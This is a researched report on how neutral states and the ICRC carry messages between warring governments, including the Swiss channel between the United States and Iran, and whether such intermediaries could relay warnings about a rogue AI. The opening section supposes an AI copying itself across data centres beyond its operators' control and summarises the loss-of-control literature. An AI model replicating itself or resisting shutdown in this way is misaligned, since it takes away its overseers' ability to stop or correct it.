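# Neutral intermediaries and protecting powers as channels between warring states, and whether they could relay warnings of a rogue AI

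## What is a neutral intermediary, and what would a rogue AI ask of one?

A neutral intermediary is a state or organisation outside a conflict that both sides allow to carry messages between them, check facts or hold assets. The best-known example is the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a private Swiss organisation to which the Geneva Conventions assign certain wartime tasks. The ICRC says it has done such work for more than 150 years. Most of the work concerns prisoners, the wounded, the dead, and families separated by a front. Whether an intermediary could also relay a warning about a rogue AI is a newer question.

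Suppose two states are at war. Engineers in one of them find an AI system copying itself from data centre to data centre. They can't stop it, and they can see from their logs that it is also running on the enemy's machines. Removing it from their own machines would achieve little while copies survive on the enemy's. Their government wants to warn the enemy and ask it to switch off the affected machines, but it closed its embassy in the enemy capital in the first week of the war.

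Both states here are belligerents, meaning parties to an armed conflict. A rogue AI is a system acting outside the control of those responsible for it, in a way they cannot promptly stop. A detection claim is one government's statement that it has found such a system, along with any evidence it offers. A shutdown request is its plea to the other side to switch off named systems, data centres or network links. An enemy could well believe the detection claim and still refuse the shutdown request.

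AI researchers mostly write of "loss of control" rather than "rogue AI", and they have not agreed on what the phrase covers. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) compares two prominent definitions. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models defines the risk as humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The International AI Safety Report, a scientific review led by Yoshua Bengio, sets a stricter test, under which the system must be outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, compared definitions across the literature and found them too diverse to yield a common one. An AI policy practitioner interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026) complained of the same problem. Strictly speaking, the phrase covers both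 a chatbot that gets round a guardrail and a superintelligent agent that resists shutdown while gathering resources across the globe.

Stix and colleagues proposed three bands of loss of control: deviation, where the harm is too small to have national consequences; bounded loss of control, where the damage is severe and containment is difficult but possible; and strict loss of control, which is permanent. Wartime warnings belong mainly in the bounded band, because a warning is worth sending only while somebody can still act on it.

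A government that tells its enemy "we have lost control of an AI" has therefore told it very little. Stating a level on a graded scale would be better, because it would at least give the enemy something to check. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* uses a five-level scale. Level 3 means several incidents with a consistent pattern across different deployments, and level 5 means the control mechanisms themselves have failed and corrective measures don't work.

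### Neutrals, good offices and protecting powers

Neutrality is partly a legal status and partly a reputation. The legal status rests on the Hague Conventions of 1907. *Neutrality* (2026), from the Swiss foreign ministry (FDFA), lists four duties of a neutral state: to stay out of other states' wars, give the parties no military support, keep its territory closed to them, and treat them equally when private firms export military equipment. The Swiss use the term "neutrality policy" for everything else a state does to make its neutrality predictable and credible. The distinction is useful, although the historian Marco Jorio, cited by Swissinfo, considers it a Swiss invention.

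In September 2026 Swiss voters rejected, by 70.15% to 29.85%, a constitutional article that would have barred the country from sanctioning belligerent states unless the United Nations had adopted the sanctions first. Switzerland can therefore keep imposing sanctions without the UN and remain legally neutral, but a state it sanctions may no longer be willing to give it a sealed letter to deliver.

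The ICRC has no army or territory, so it relies almost entirely on its reputation. According to its *Access beyond front lines*, the ICRC refrains from saying publicly who is right, on the theory that warring parties will then give it access they deny to others. This doesn't always work. According to the ICRC's own history, communist governments during the Cold War took it for a Western body and turned it away.

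Good offices, in the narrow sense, are help that makes contact possible, such as a venue or a message service, without proposing terms, which is part of mediation. Diplomats don't use these terms consistently. The Swiss FDFA's *Good offices* (2026) uses the phrase for everything Switzerland does between quarrelling states, including mediation, and uses "facilitation" for bringing parties together without taking part in their talks. The narrow sense fits an AI warning better, since a neutral can relay one without having a view on how the war should end.

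Under Article 3 of the *1907 Convention for the Pacific Settlement of International Disputes*, states outside a conflict may offer good offices or mediation during hostilities, and neither side may treat the offer as an unfriendly act. Their proposals are only advice. Under Article 7, accepting mediation does not interrupt military operations unless the parties agree otherwise. A neutral could therefore relay a warning about a rogue AI without a ceasefire.

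A protecting power is a state that, with the consent of both sides, looks after one state's interests in the territory of another with which it has broken relations or is at war. Two separate legal systems use the term. Article 45 of the *Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations* (1961) allows a state that has broken off relations to entrust its interests to a third state acceptable to the host. The Geneva Conventions contain a system for watching over prisoners and civilians in wartime. The ICRC's legal casebook describes the Geneva system as unused in recent years. Switzerland held eight protecting power mandates in February 2026, but these fall under the Vienna system because, as the Swiss FDFA describes them, they arise when states break off diplomatic or consular relations. The mandates can also include acting as a channel of communication, which matters for relaying a warning.

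### Four jobs

Whatever its formal title, a go-between can carry a message, vouch for its origin, check the facts, and hold what each side has pledged until both have done their part.

Carrying a message is the least an intermediary could be asked to do. During the First World War, the ICRC passed on belligerents' complaints about each other, such as those over the bombing of medical installations and the sinking of hospital ships. These complaints were fairly close to what a detection claim would look like, because they were accusations that the recipient did not want to hear but received anyway. The carrier need not be able to read the message. Article 40 of the *Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations* requires third states to protect official communications in transit, including messages in code or cipher.

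Vouching means assuring the recipient that a message comes from the government whose name is on it. In peacetime, embassies do this: an ambassador presents credentials, and the host ministry then knows which government the ambassador speaks for. Once the embassies close, somebody else has to supply the assurance. In the Swiss link between Tehran and Washington, according to Swiss Review, Swiss staff in Tehran deal with a section of the foreign ministry in Bern, which deals with the US embassy there. The same offices handle the messages year after year, so a forger would presumably have to break into the chain or imitate someone in it. Vouching doesn't show that a message is true, so a government can be sure that a warning came from its enemy and still think it a trick.

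Inspecting means going to look. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the ICRC offered to have its delegates check that Soviet ships carried no weapons, but the superpowers settled before it could organise the inspections. The commission of inquiry in the 1907 Convention is an older, more formal procedure. The parties first sign an agreement that sets out which facts the commissioners will examine and what powers they have. Both sides then present documents and witnesses. The commissioners may visit a site only with the permission of the state that controls the territory, and the parties need supply information only "as fully as they may think possible". The final report states the facts, and each side is free to decide what to do about them.

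That sounds like a rough fit for a disputed detection claim, but Article 9 recommends such commissions only for disputes that involve neither honour nor vital interests. Most people would consider a data centre that runs an army's planning software a vital interest, so the rogue AI case falls outside the disputes the signatories had in mind.

Holding addresses the problem of who goes first. In an escrow, a third party keeps an asset and releases it only once the parties have met stated conditions. Algeria was the intermediary in an arrangement of this kind between Iran and the United States in 1981. A looser version involves no asset. In Afghanistan in 1999, the warring parties asked the ICRC to help with a simultaneous release of detainees, so that neither had to free its prisoners first and trust the other to follow. In a rogue AI case, the neutral would hold a pair of promises, such as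 "we switch off this cluster when you switch off that one".

All four jobs depend on consent. The ICRC's *Neutral intermediary* states that the organisation can act only with the agreement of the parties involved.

### Direct and relayed channels

A direct channel, such as a hotline, connects two governments without a third party. In a relayed channel, a neutral receives a message from one side and delivers it to the other. A direct channel is better for a technical warning in almost every way, because fewer people handle the message, it arrives sooner, and the engineers at each end can ask each other questions. But direct channels tend to be cut during a war.

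Part of the reason is that when states break off diplomatic relations, which exist by mutual consent, their embassies close and the staff go home. Article 45 of the *Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations* obliges the host to protect the premises and archives even in armed conflict, but no staff remain to take a message. A hotline may formally remain in place, but no rule can make the other side answer.

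Leaders at war also avoid direct talks because they fear being seen to talk. Mastro, in *The Costs of Conversation*, argues that before agreeing to talks they consider whether the enemy will take their openness for weakness, and how it might change its strategy if it does. In her account, they talk only when they think they have shown enough strength not to look weak and believe the enemy has limited capacity to escalate. Her main cases are North Vietnam in the Vietnam War, China in the Korean War, and China and India in their 1962 war. Reiter (2019), in *Book Review Roundtable • The Costs of Conversation*, gives the example of Hitler, who dismissed suggestions of talks with the Soviet Union in late 1942 because he thought a moment of weakness was the wrong time to negotiate.

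Mastro is explaining peace talks, not technical warnings, but a warning could be riskier to send than an offer of peace. A government that sends one may be admitting that a rogue AI is loose in its computers and that it can't remove it. It would be telling this to the enemy, which is best placed to take advantage.

A relay probably makes it somewhat easier for a state to send a message, since a neutral can deliver it quietly and the sender can deny having sent it. Article 8 of the 1907 Convention recommends that states on the brink of war each choose a power to act for them. The chosen powers talk to each other, and the disputants stop all direct communication on the subject for up to thirty days unless they agree otherwise. This cooling-off period seems unlikely to work for software that copies itself, though it may be sensible for a border quarrel.

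### Why a rogue AI is an unusual subject

Much of the work of intermediaries has involved trades, such as prisoner exchanges. A rogue AI is different because the same system may harm both sides at once. This ought to make the intermediary's task easier, since a state that would never do its enemy a favour might still act to save itself. But each side may also believe that the other is suffering more, and decide to wait.

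The state receiving the warning may also suspect that the AI is an enemy weapon. In one of RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercises, participants played a committee of senior US officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents, and proper attribution of the attack emerged as a key need for any international response. The exercise simulated only one government. In a real war, the obvious suspect would be the enemy, which is also the state sending the warning.

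The evidence would also be hard to share, because it would consist of things like server logs, network addresses and perhaps parts of the model itself, much of which a military would normally hide. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) looked at how rival states could check each other's claims about AI. They think that physical access, such as inspectors in data centres, can often substitute for technology that doesn't exist yet, and that most of the methods they describe need years of research first. They also assume substantial political will to cooperate, which a war would badly strain, since the chips an inspector would count in a belligerent's data centre are a military asset.

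An intermediary would also have to work quickly. The ICRC flew more than 1,000 detainees of the Yemen conflict home in October 2020, after months of negotiations. That is a reasonable pace for a prisoner release. No one knows how fast a rogue AI would spread, but if a neutral needed months to get both sides to agree on a procedure, its warning would very likely come too late.

The shutdown request may be the hardest part. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) says that responders must identify the hardware the system is running on, and that switching it off is relatively straightforward if it is confined to data centres. But the recipient may be using those data centres for intelligence, logistics or targeting, and would have to turn them off in the middle of a war on its enemy's word. A government that had found no rogue AI would have good reason to send the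 same request. A warning that the sender knows to be untrue, or disguises as someone else's, is a false-flag alarm, and if a neutral delivered one, its credibility would have helped the attack.

A neutral could surely carry the letter in the opening case. It is much less clear whether it could vouch for the letter in time, inspect anything either army would let it see, or keep two shutdowns balanced while the system was still spreading. The older cases can at least partly show which of these four jobs a neutral could do when the threat is a rogue AI.

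## How do protecting powers work under the Geneva Conventions, and why are they so rarely appointed?

The four Geneva Conventions of 1949 deal with wounded soldiers, wounded and shipwrecked sailors, prisoners of war, and civilians in enemy hands. In a war between states, each belligerent is supposed to have a neutral state, called a protecting power, check how the enemy treats its people. The clauses on this are almost identical in all four Conventions, so lawyers cite them together. Article 8/8/8/9, meaning Article 8 in the first three Conventions and Article 9 in the fourth, sets out the protecting power's job. Article 10/10/10/11 covers substitutes, and Article 11/11/11/12 covers disputes. Belligerents have used the system in only a handful of wars since 1949.

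### Before 1949

Protecting powers existed before any treaty covered them. *Prisoners of War and the Protecting Power* (1961), an article in the American Journal of International Law, mentions an American vice consul who inspected a camp for Japanese prisoners some time before the First World War and tasted the meal the guards were serving.

States have often been more willing to inspect others than to be inspected themselves. Early in the First World War, Germany tightly limited neutral visits to its camps, and by 1916 the United States, then neutral, had persuaded it to lift most of these limits. When the United States entered the war in 1917, its Secretary of War argued that only a treaty could give Germany the right to send the Swiss into American camps. President Wilson apparently overruled him.

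Article 86 of the 1929 convention on prisoners of war let a protecting power's delegates go anywhere prisoners were interned and talk to them, as a general rule without witnesses.

Neutrals did this work on a large scale during the Second World War. In 1945 Switzerland alone represented 34 belligerents, often representing two enemies in each other's territory. According to Jean Pictet's commentary on the 1949 prisoners' convention, quoted in the 1961 article, this double role made the neutral a kind of umpire. It could press each side to improve conditions by pointing to that side's own men in the other's camps.

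But the ICRC estimated that about 70% of all prisoners of war had no protecting power. Germany said Poland, Yugoslavia and several other enemies were no longer states, so it refused to let any neutral act for their captured soldiers. The Soviet Union saw no need to consider an Italian proposal that both sides apply the 1929 convention. Japan promised to apply the convention with suitable changes, but never let protecting powers work in anything like the normal way.

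### The 1949 rules

The 1949 drafters tried to close these gaps. Article 86 of the old convention referred to the "possibility" of collaboration by protecting powers. Article 8 of the *Geneva Convention Relative to the Treatment of Prisoners of War* (1949) says that the Convention "shall be applied" with their cooperation and under their scrutiny. Under Article 2, the Convention covers any armed conflict between its parties, even if one of them does not recognise a state of war.

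The 1949 text of Article 8 leaves the procedure for appointing a protecting power to general international law, which in practice means that three governments have to agree. The belligerent that wants protection chooses a neutral state, the neutral state accepts, and the enemy consents to its working on enemy territory. The protecting power may also appoint delegates in addition to its diplomats, from its own nationals or those of other neutral states, but the state where they will work must approve each of them. The negotiators deleted a draft clause that would have required that state to give "serious grounds" for rejecting a delegate.

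Article 126 of the Third Geneva Convention gives delegates the right to visit prisoners of war, and Article 143 of the Fourth gives them a matching right for civilians. According to the Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law's *Protecting Powers*, delegates also assess living conditions in places of detention and occupied territory, supervise the distribution of relief, and check that trials are fair, especially where the accused could be executed. Prisoners and civilians can bring their own cases to the delegates.

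Part of a protecting power's job is to carry information between the warring states. Under Article 23 of the prisoners' convention, a belligerent must tell the enemy, through the protecting powers, where its prisoner-of-war camps are. A government would not normally give an enemy air force a list of places on its territory, but both sides gain from this one because the camps hold the enemy's own soldiers. Some notices also oblige the recipient to act. Under Article 12, if a state hands prisoners to an ally and the protecting power notifies it that the ally is mistreating them, the state must correct the situation or ask for the prisoners back.

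*Prisoners of War and the Protecting Power* quotes the jurist Erik Castrén, who described a protecting power as a caretaker that decides for itself how to do the work. The belligerent it represents can make requests through diplomatic channels but cannot give orders, and the protecting power may refuse a request that would hurt its own interests or infringe the enemy's lawful rights. The Convention also requires delegates to take account of the "imperative necessities of security" of the state they are working in, which gives a reluctant host broad grounds for restricting them.

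If the belligerents disagree about what the Convention means, Article 11 requires the protecting powers to offer their good offices. They can propose that the two sides meet, possibly on neutral territory, and the belligerents must give effect to the proposal. Kolanowski (2017), in slides on the ICRC's updated commentaries to the Conventions, noted that this conciliation procedure has sometimes not been followed in practice, but that the rules have not lapsed through disuse.

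### If nobody is named

Article 10 provides fallbacks. The parties to the Convention may agree at any time to give all of a protecting power's duties to an impartial organisation. If prisoners have neither a protecting power nor such an organisation, the state holding them must ask a neutral state or an impartial organisation to take on those duties. If that fails, it must request or accept the services of a humanitarian body such as the ICRC to perform only the humanitarian duties.

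So a state holding prisoners could in theory choose the inspector of its own camps. All the Communist countries and Portugal entered reservations saying they would not recognise such a choice unless the prisoners' own government agreed. *Prisoners of War and the Protecting Power* finds merit in their objection, since a government that still exists ought to pick its own representative.

France had wanted a standing international body to do a protecting power's work whenever none was available. The 1949 conference put the idea into a resolution. The Soviet Union opposed it, arguing that the Conventions had already solved the problem, and by 1961 nobody seems to have taken any step to set up the body.

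*Additional Protocol I*, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Conventions for wars between states, finally spelled out a procedure for appointments. Article 5 goes like this:

1. From the start of the conflict, each belligerent must designate a protecting power without delay, and must let the enemy's choice get to work once it has accepted it.
2. If either side has no protecting power, the ICRC must offer its good offices. It may ask that side for at least five states it would like to act for it, and ask the enemy for at least five it would accept in that role. The lists are due within two weeks.
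3. The ICRC compares the lists and asks any state named on both whether it will serve.
4. If there is still no protecting power, the belligerents must accept without delay an offer from the ICRC, or another impartial and effective organisation, to act as a substitute. The substitute can function only with their consent.

The last step comes close to contradicting itself, but the negotiators needed that wording to reach agreement. *New Life for the Laws of War* (1981), an article by a participant in the negotiations, cites the Soviet delegate, who said the compromise was acceptable because both the protecting power and any substitute would need the other side's consent. A belligerent that wants no inspectors can therefore follow every step without accepting any.

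The lists of five come from the Protocol, although the Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law describes them as part of the Conventions. The Protocol binds only the states that have joined it. The United States signed it in 1977 but has not ratified it.

### The peacetime mandate

Article 45 of the *Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations* provides for a diplomatic kind of protecting power, which can guard a state's empty mission buildings and help its citizens but has little to do with prisoners. A state can appoint one even if it has only recalled its mission. Under Article 46, a state with no mission in a country may ask another state's embassy to protect its interests there temporarily, if the host consents beforehand.

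Neither article requires a war or gives anyone the right to enter a prison camp. This sort of representation is fairly ordinary. In 1955, according to *Prisoners of War and the Protecting Power*, the United States was representing some 25 states, to varying degrees, in about 80 others. The Swiss mandate between the United States and Iran is another example.

A state can hold the diplomatic and Geneva mandates at once. Under Article 5 of the Protocol, warring states can appoint a protecting power for the Geneva Conventions even if a neutral already has a diplomatic mandate or their embassies stay open during the fighting. In practice the two mandates tend to overlap, because a neutral that is already guarding the embassy is the obvious candidate to visit the prisoners. This overlap makes it hard to count how many protecting powers have been appointed under the Conventions since 1949.

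### The appointments since 1949

According to *The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law*, no state has accepted the role in any conflict since 1949, but *New Life for the Laws of War* cites a survey by the lawyer Georges Abi-Saab that found two cases. In the Suez crisis of 1956, protecting powers covered French and British interests, though not Israeli ones. The other case was Goa, the Portuguese territory that India seized in 1961. A protecting power was already in place there because India and Portugal had broken off relations, and it was allowed to continue under the Geneva Conventions once the fighting began.

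The list usually includes two later wars as well. In the India-Pakistan war of 1971, Switzerland represented each side in the other's country. In the Falklands war of 1982, it represented British interests in Argentina, while Brazil represented Argentine interests in Britain.

Most of the disagreement is over what counts as an appointment. Britain had not yet joined the 1949 Conventions at the time of Suez, so a strict reader can exclude the British mandate. The power in Goa began as a diplomatic representative, and nobody chose it for the war. In 1971 and 1982, the neutrals also stepped in as diplomatic relations broke down, so a strict reader could call those Vienna mandates that took on some wartime work. Publication dates also explain some of the disagreement, since an article from 1981 could not include the Falklands.

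Even so, the Practical Guide's "no State has ever" looks too strong, because the objection about ratification applies to Britain but not to the French mandate at Suez. The ICRC casebook's "in recent years" is safer. The total is tiny on any count, and all four of these wars were short. For extended conflicts, *New Life for the Laws of War* calls the system's failure "absolute".

### Why so few

Protecting powers are rarely appointed partly because many wars fall outside the system. Bugnion points out in *The Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949* that most armed conflicts after 1949 were civil wars, to which only Article 3 of the Conventions specifically applied. Article 3 lets an impartial body such as the ICRC offer its services but does not mention protecting powers. An appointment rate calculated over all wars would therefore make the system look worse than it is, though the rate would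 still be low if it counted only the wars the system covers.

Lawyers have several explanations for why protecting powers are so rarely appointed. One is that governments don't like to admit they are at war, and naming a protecting power comes close to an admission. Article 2 was meant to make the admission unnecessary, but governments may still worry about how an appointment will look. Goa fits this explanation quite well, because the protecting power there was in place before the fighting started and neither government had to announce anything new.

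The fear that appointing a protecting power would imply recognising the enemy is a better-supported explanation. Germany used the recognition argument to keep neutrals away from Polish and Yugoslav prisoners, and in the Suez conflict the missing protecting powers were those between Egypt and Israel, which Egypt did not recognise. Under Articles 4 and 5 of the 1977 *Additional Protocol I*, neither applying the treaties nor accepting a protecting power changes the parties' legal status. Appointments did not noticeably increase afterwards. The Falklands war offers little evidence of whether these provisions work, because Britain and Argentina had long recognised each other.

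Few neutrals are acceptable to both sides. In 2022, for example, Russia refused to let Switzerland represent Ukraine. But a shortage of neutrals does not explain why American prisoners in North Vietnam had no protecting power. Egypt agreed to take the role in late December 1965, and Hanoi rebuffed the request on 10 January 1966. The Practical Guide's explanation for the disuse of protecting powers, that neutral states won't take the job, does not fit this case.

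It is harder to judge how much the burden on neutral states discourages appointments. Touring camps across a large country takes far more people than guarding an empty embassy, and a neutral that reports abuses may make an enemy of the government it reports on. This could well put some states off. Still, Switzerland acted for 34 belligerents in 1945, and money does not seem to have been what stopped Egypt.

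The ICRC now does this work almost alone, according to the Practical Guide. If the ICRC is already visiting the prisoners, a belligerent has little reason to argue over which neutral state should visit them too. Bugnion says belligerents broadly applied the Conventions in the wars of 1971 and 1982, with difficulties each time, so this explanation probably holds for wars in which both sides accept some scrutiny.

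The ICRC's work as a substitute can't explain the absence of protecting powers in wars where the ICRC was kept out too. In Korea, the United Nations Command let the ICRC work normally with the Communist prisoners it held, but the Communist side rejected every ICRC attempt to work north of the front. The ICRC never got access to prisoners in North Vietnam either. In the worst cases, the main reason seems to have been that the government holding the prisoners did not want outsiders to see them. *Prisoners of War and the Protecting Power* noted in 1961 that the system would work until a belligerent rejected every neutral its enemy proposed.

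An AI mandate would avoid some of these problems. Two governments that already recognise each other could write it to cover incidents in peace or war, so that using it would not amount to admitting that they were at war. Relaying messages would also cost little. But neutrals that both sides trusted and that understood the technology would be harder to find than neutrals able to inspect a camp, and no equivalent of the ICRC has a treaty role in AI incidents that could serve as a fallback. Governments would probably be more reluctant to allow inspections, since inspecting a data centre would reveal more about a war effort than inspecting a prison camp. The two sides would also have to choose the neutral before an emergency, because spending two weeks comparing lists of candidates would be too slow while a rogue AI was spreading.

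## How does Switzerland carry messages between the United States and Iran?

Iranian students seized the US embassy in Tehran in 1979 and took its staff hostage. The United States broke off relations in April 1980 and asked Switzerland to look after its interests in Iran. Switzerland has done so since 21 May 1980, according to *Welcome* (Bangerter, 2026), a page written by the Swiss ambassador in Tehran. The mandate is diplomatic, but since 28 February 2026 it has also had to operate during a war between the two countries.

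Switzerland represents American interests in Iran, while Pakistan looks after Iranian interests in Washington. But the Swiss carry messages in both directions, so Iran can reply through the country that formally represents its enemy.

Most of the everyday work is consular. AFP's *Switzerland closes Tehran embassy but maintains 'open line' between US, Iran* (2026) lists passport requests, changes of civil status and protection for US citizens in Iran. The Swiss can also offer to act as a go-between without waiting for either side to ask.

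### The route of a message

*Swiss Back Channel Helped Defuse U.S.-Iran Crisis* (Hinshaw, Parkinson and Faucon, 2020), a Wall Street Journal article, gives the fullest public account. Swiss diplomats told the newspaper that a secure government network links the Swiss embassy in Tehran with the foreign ministry in Bern and the Swiss embassy in Washington. In Tehran, messages arrive on an encrypted fax machine in a sealed room, and only the most senior officials have the key cards needed to use it. The ambassador can then hand-deliver the message to the Iranian foreign ministry, and Iran's reply returns by the same route.

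The American end of the channel is less clear. Swiss Review reports that the ministry in Bern deals with the US embassy there, while the Journal describes a Swiss network that reaches Washington. Both accounts could be right, because the Swiss could use either route.

Swiss mediation also lets the two governments exchange encrypted messages without showing each other their cipher systems. *US government uses Swiss diplomatic network to communicate with Iran* (2020), an article on a specialist blog, explains that a direct encrypted line would require both governments to use the same algorithms, and neither likes to reveal its systems to the other.

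Both sides have to trust Swiss equipment, and Iran in particular has some reason to doubt it. In 1970 the CIA and West German intelligence secretly took over Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines, which gave them easier access to the encrypted traffic of over 100 countries. The Swiss government always got the secure versions. But in November 2020 the Swiss broadcaster SRF reported that another Swiss firm, Omnisec, had sold weaker devices even to Swiss federal agencies. The blog's identification of the machines used on the Tehran line is only a guess.

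Swiss diplomats compare the job to a postman's, but Mavris writes in *‘Crown jewel’ or diplomatic relic?* that Switzerland occasionally passes on a message with "contextual explanation". Outsiders don't know exactly what this means, according to Mavris, because the foreign ministry says almost nothing about how the mandate works in practice. Explaining why Washington chose a certain phrase could prevent a misreading, but the explanation would be the envoy's interpretation, and Iran might mistake it for Washington's.

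According to Hinshaw and colleagues, the ambassador also regularly visits Washington to explain Iranian politics to Pentagon, State Department and intelligence officials in closed sessions.

Laurent Goetschel, who directs the Swisspeace research institute, told Mavris that none of this amounts to mediation. The Swiss have mediated only occasionally, on narrow matters such as prisoner exchanges. In December 2019 the United States and Iran released prisoners at the same time in a hangar at Zurich airport. The US envoy for Iran, Brian Hook, and the Iranian foreign minister, Javad Zarif, sat in separate rooms while the Swiss directed the exchange.

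President Trump apparently hoped to talk to Iran directly. After reimposing sanctions on the country, he gave the Swiss a phone number to pass to the Iranians and said he would like them to call. As of January 2020, Iran was still communicating through the Swiss.

### January 2020

On 3 January 2020 a US strike killed Qassem Soleimani, the most important general in Iran's Revolutionary Guard. US officials told Hinshaw and colleagues that they sent a first note through the Swiss as soon as Washington had confirmed his death, urging Iran not to escalate. The Swiss ambassador, Markus Leitner, handed it to Foreign Minister Zarif early that morning. The published accounts give no exact times, so we can say only that the message reached him within hours.

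A US official briefed on Zarif's response said that he called the US secretary of state, Mike Pompeo, a bully and blamed the United States for all the problems.

On 4 January Trump tweeted that he had picked out 52 targets in case Iran retaliated. On 5 January Zarif taunted him publicly, but the same day he called Leitner with a message for Washington that US officials described as more restrained. This message came two days after the American note. Tehran presumably spent most of that time deciding what to say, so faster transmission would not have shortened the delay much.

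Iran then fired missiles at two bases that housed American troops, killing nobody. Asia Business Daily's *US and Iran Reverse Crisis Through Secret Messages via Swiss Embassy*, citing the New York Times, reports that the Swiss embassy in Tehran then sent an encrypted fax in which Iran said the attack was its retaliation for Soleimani and would end there. This may have been the most useful message of the week, because Washington could track the missiles but could not tell whether Tehran planned to fire more.

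It is hard to say how much the channel helped. The US officials who said it helped prevent miscalculation mostly spoke anonymously, and the Swiss ministry confirmed only that an exchange had taken place. Both governments also seem to have wanted to stop the escalation. Welti (2026), in *Switzerland's former ambassador to Iran*, argues that Swiss messages helped contain the crisis. He once ran such communications, but he writes that he "can only assume" what was passed in January 2020.

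### The channel in the 2026 war

American and Iranian negotiators held a third round of indirect talks in Geneva on 26 February 2026, through Omani go-betweens. Two days later the United States and Israel attacked Iran. Switzerland had reduced its Swiss staff in Tehran from 14 to 10 in the days before the attack, but consular officials said afterwards that they had received no warning.

According to the FDFA's *Situation in the Middle East* (2026), a running log of Swiss statements, the ministry declared the channel active on the first day of the war and open to both sides in both directions. *U.S.-Iran diplomatic channel remains open, Switzerland says* (Farge, 2026) reports that the ministry repeated this to Reuters on 2 March, again without details. Four more Swiss employees left Iran on 3 March. On 11 March the ambassador and the last five employees left overland, and Switzerland temporarily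 closed the embassy. It had also closed the embassy the previous summer, from 20 June to 6 July, according to the Swiss government's *Switzerland reopens its embassy in Iran* (2025).

The ministry held that the mandate does not depend on location. According to NEWS.ru, a spokeswoman told the Russian agency TASS that messages travelled over secure lines and that diplomats did not have to be in Tehran to relay them. She added that both governments had agreed to Switzerland continuing in the role.

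In January 2020 a Swiss ambassador delivered the message in person at the Iranian foreign minister's office, but after 11 March 2026 there was no Swiss ambassador in Tehran. The Swiss could have gone through Iran's embassy in Bern or phoned the minister, but the Swiss foreign ministry has not said what it did. The change could matter for authentication, since a minister can recognise an ambassador he knows more easily than a voice on the phone or a document sent electronically.

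Switzerland could represent the Americans without helping them fight. On 14 March the Swiss government rejected two US requests for military overflights connected with the war but approved a maintenance flight and two transport flights.

On 8 April the two sides agreed to a ceasefire that Pakistan had mediated. Later that month, after consulting both governments, Switzerland sent four employees back to Tehran under a chargé d'affaires to prepare to reopen the embassy, though they could not yet offer consular services. The Swiss government's *Swiss embassy in Tehran to gradually reopen* (2026) states that the channel had stayed open throughout the closure.

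The Swiss role became much more visible in June. The United States and Iran signed a memorandum of understanding on 17 June. Talks on carrying it out began on 21 June, two days later than planned, at the Bürgenstock, a hotel above Lake Lucerne. Vice-President JD Vance led the American delegation, and the speaker of parliament, Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf, led the Iranian delegation. Pakistan and Qatar mediated, and Switzerland provided the venue and security. After overnight talks, the parties agreed on a roadmap to a final agreement within 60 days.

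According to the FDFA's *Memorandum of Understanding between the USA and Iran* (2026), the Swiss foreign minister, Ignazio Cassis, said the parties trusted Switzerland particularly because of its mandate as a protecting power. That is plausible, though he had a clear interest in saying so. The ceasefire broke down on 8 July, and the memorandum later collapsed too.

### What is known about its use

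The Swiss have said repeatedly that the channel was open, but not how many messages, if any, went through it, who sent them or what they concerned. On the day of the April ceasefire, the ministry described the channel as "open and available to the parties" and refused to comment further, citing confidentiality.

When the carrier of an important message has become known, it has usually been a country other than Switzerland. Pakistani officials delivered a 15-point American ceasefire proposal to Iran on 25 March. Around the start of November, Qatar reportedly delivered a letter from Vance to Iran's security chief, Mohsen Rezaei, according to the Nigerian Tribune's *Iran sees ‘positive shift’ in US approach after Vance’s letter*. Later that month, Iran's ambassador to Pakistan said Iran and the United States were exchanging messages through Qatar and Pakistan, according to Yeni Safak's *Iran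 and US exchange messages via Qatar and Pakistan, envoy says*.

This is weaker evidence against the Swiss than it looks, because they consider confidentiality part of their service, while mediators often want their role known. The January 2020 exchange was also secret until officials described it to reporters about a week later.

The public record since August shows that Switzerland offered to help and had a working embassy, but it shows no particular message being carried between the United States and Iran. Trump had announced talks with Iran for 3 August, and Tehran denied that any were planned. That day a Swiss spokesman said his government was in contact with all the countries involved and would provide its good offices if they wished, according to Gazeta.ru's *В Швейцарии рассказали о контактах с США и Ираном по переговорам* (2026). The Iranian and Swiss presidents met at the UN General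 Assembly in September, according to Press TV's *Iran will resist pressure, force-based policies, President Pezeshkian tells Swiss counterpart* (2026), which gives the Iranian account.

A new Swiss ambassador, Georg Steiner, presented his credentials in Tehran on 3 November, according to the Tehran Times' *Pezeshkian receives credentials of five new ambassadors*. On 25 November, after Iranian attacks on American targets in Bahrain and Kuwait, the United States told its citizens to leave Iran immediately. They could still contact the US interests section of the Swiss embassy for help, according to Mediafax's *SUA le cer cetățenilor să părăsească imediat Iranul*.

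### The dispute in Switzerland

The outbreak of war revived a Swiss argument about whether the mandate is worth having. Swissinfo's *Debate flares over Swiss protecting power mandate in Iran* (2026) collected the main positions. Franziska Roth, a Social Democratic senator, wants the government to give the mandate up. She calls it the main reason Switzerland is soft on the Iranian regime, and says Switzerland declined to adopt certain EU sanctions because of it. Gerhard Pfister of the Centre Party thinks Swiss good offices have done the Iranian people a disservice for years and that the war has made the mandate unnecessary.

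Elisabeth Schneider-Schneiter, from Pfister's party, disagrees with him and wants Switzerland to use its position to calm the conflict and to offer Geneva for negotiations. Monika Schmutz Kirgöz, the ministry's head of Middle East affairs, considers it crucial to keep the channel open. The defenders' argument, as Welti puts it, is that even during a war someone must be able to speak to both sides.

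Roland Rino Büchel of the Swiss People's Party is between the camps. He thinks people overrate the mandate, which is mostly consular work, but that closing a channel would be bad and pointless. He expected Switzerland to have no important role until the fighting eased, and then to be useful as a platform for talks. The Bürgenstock talks in June fit that prediction fairly well.

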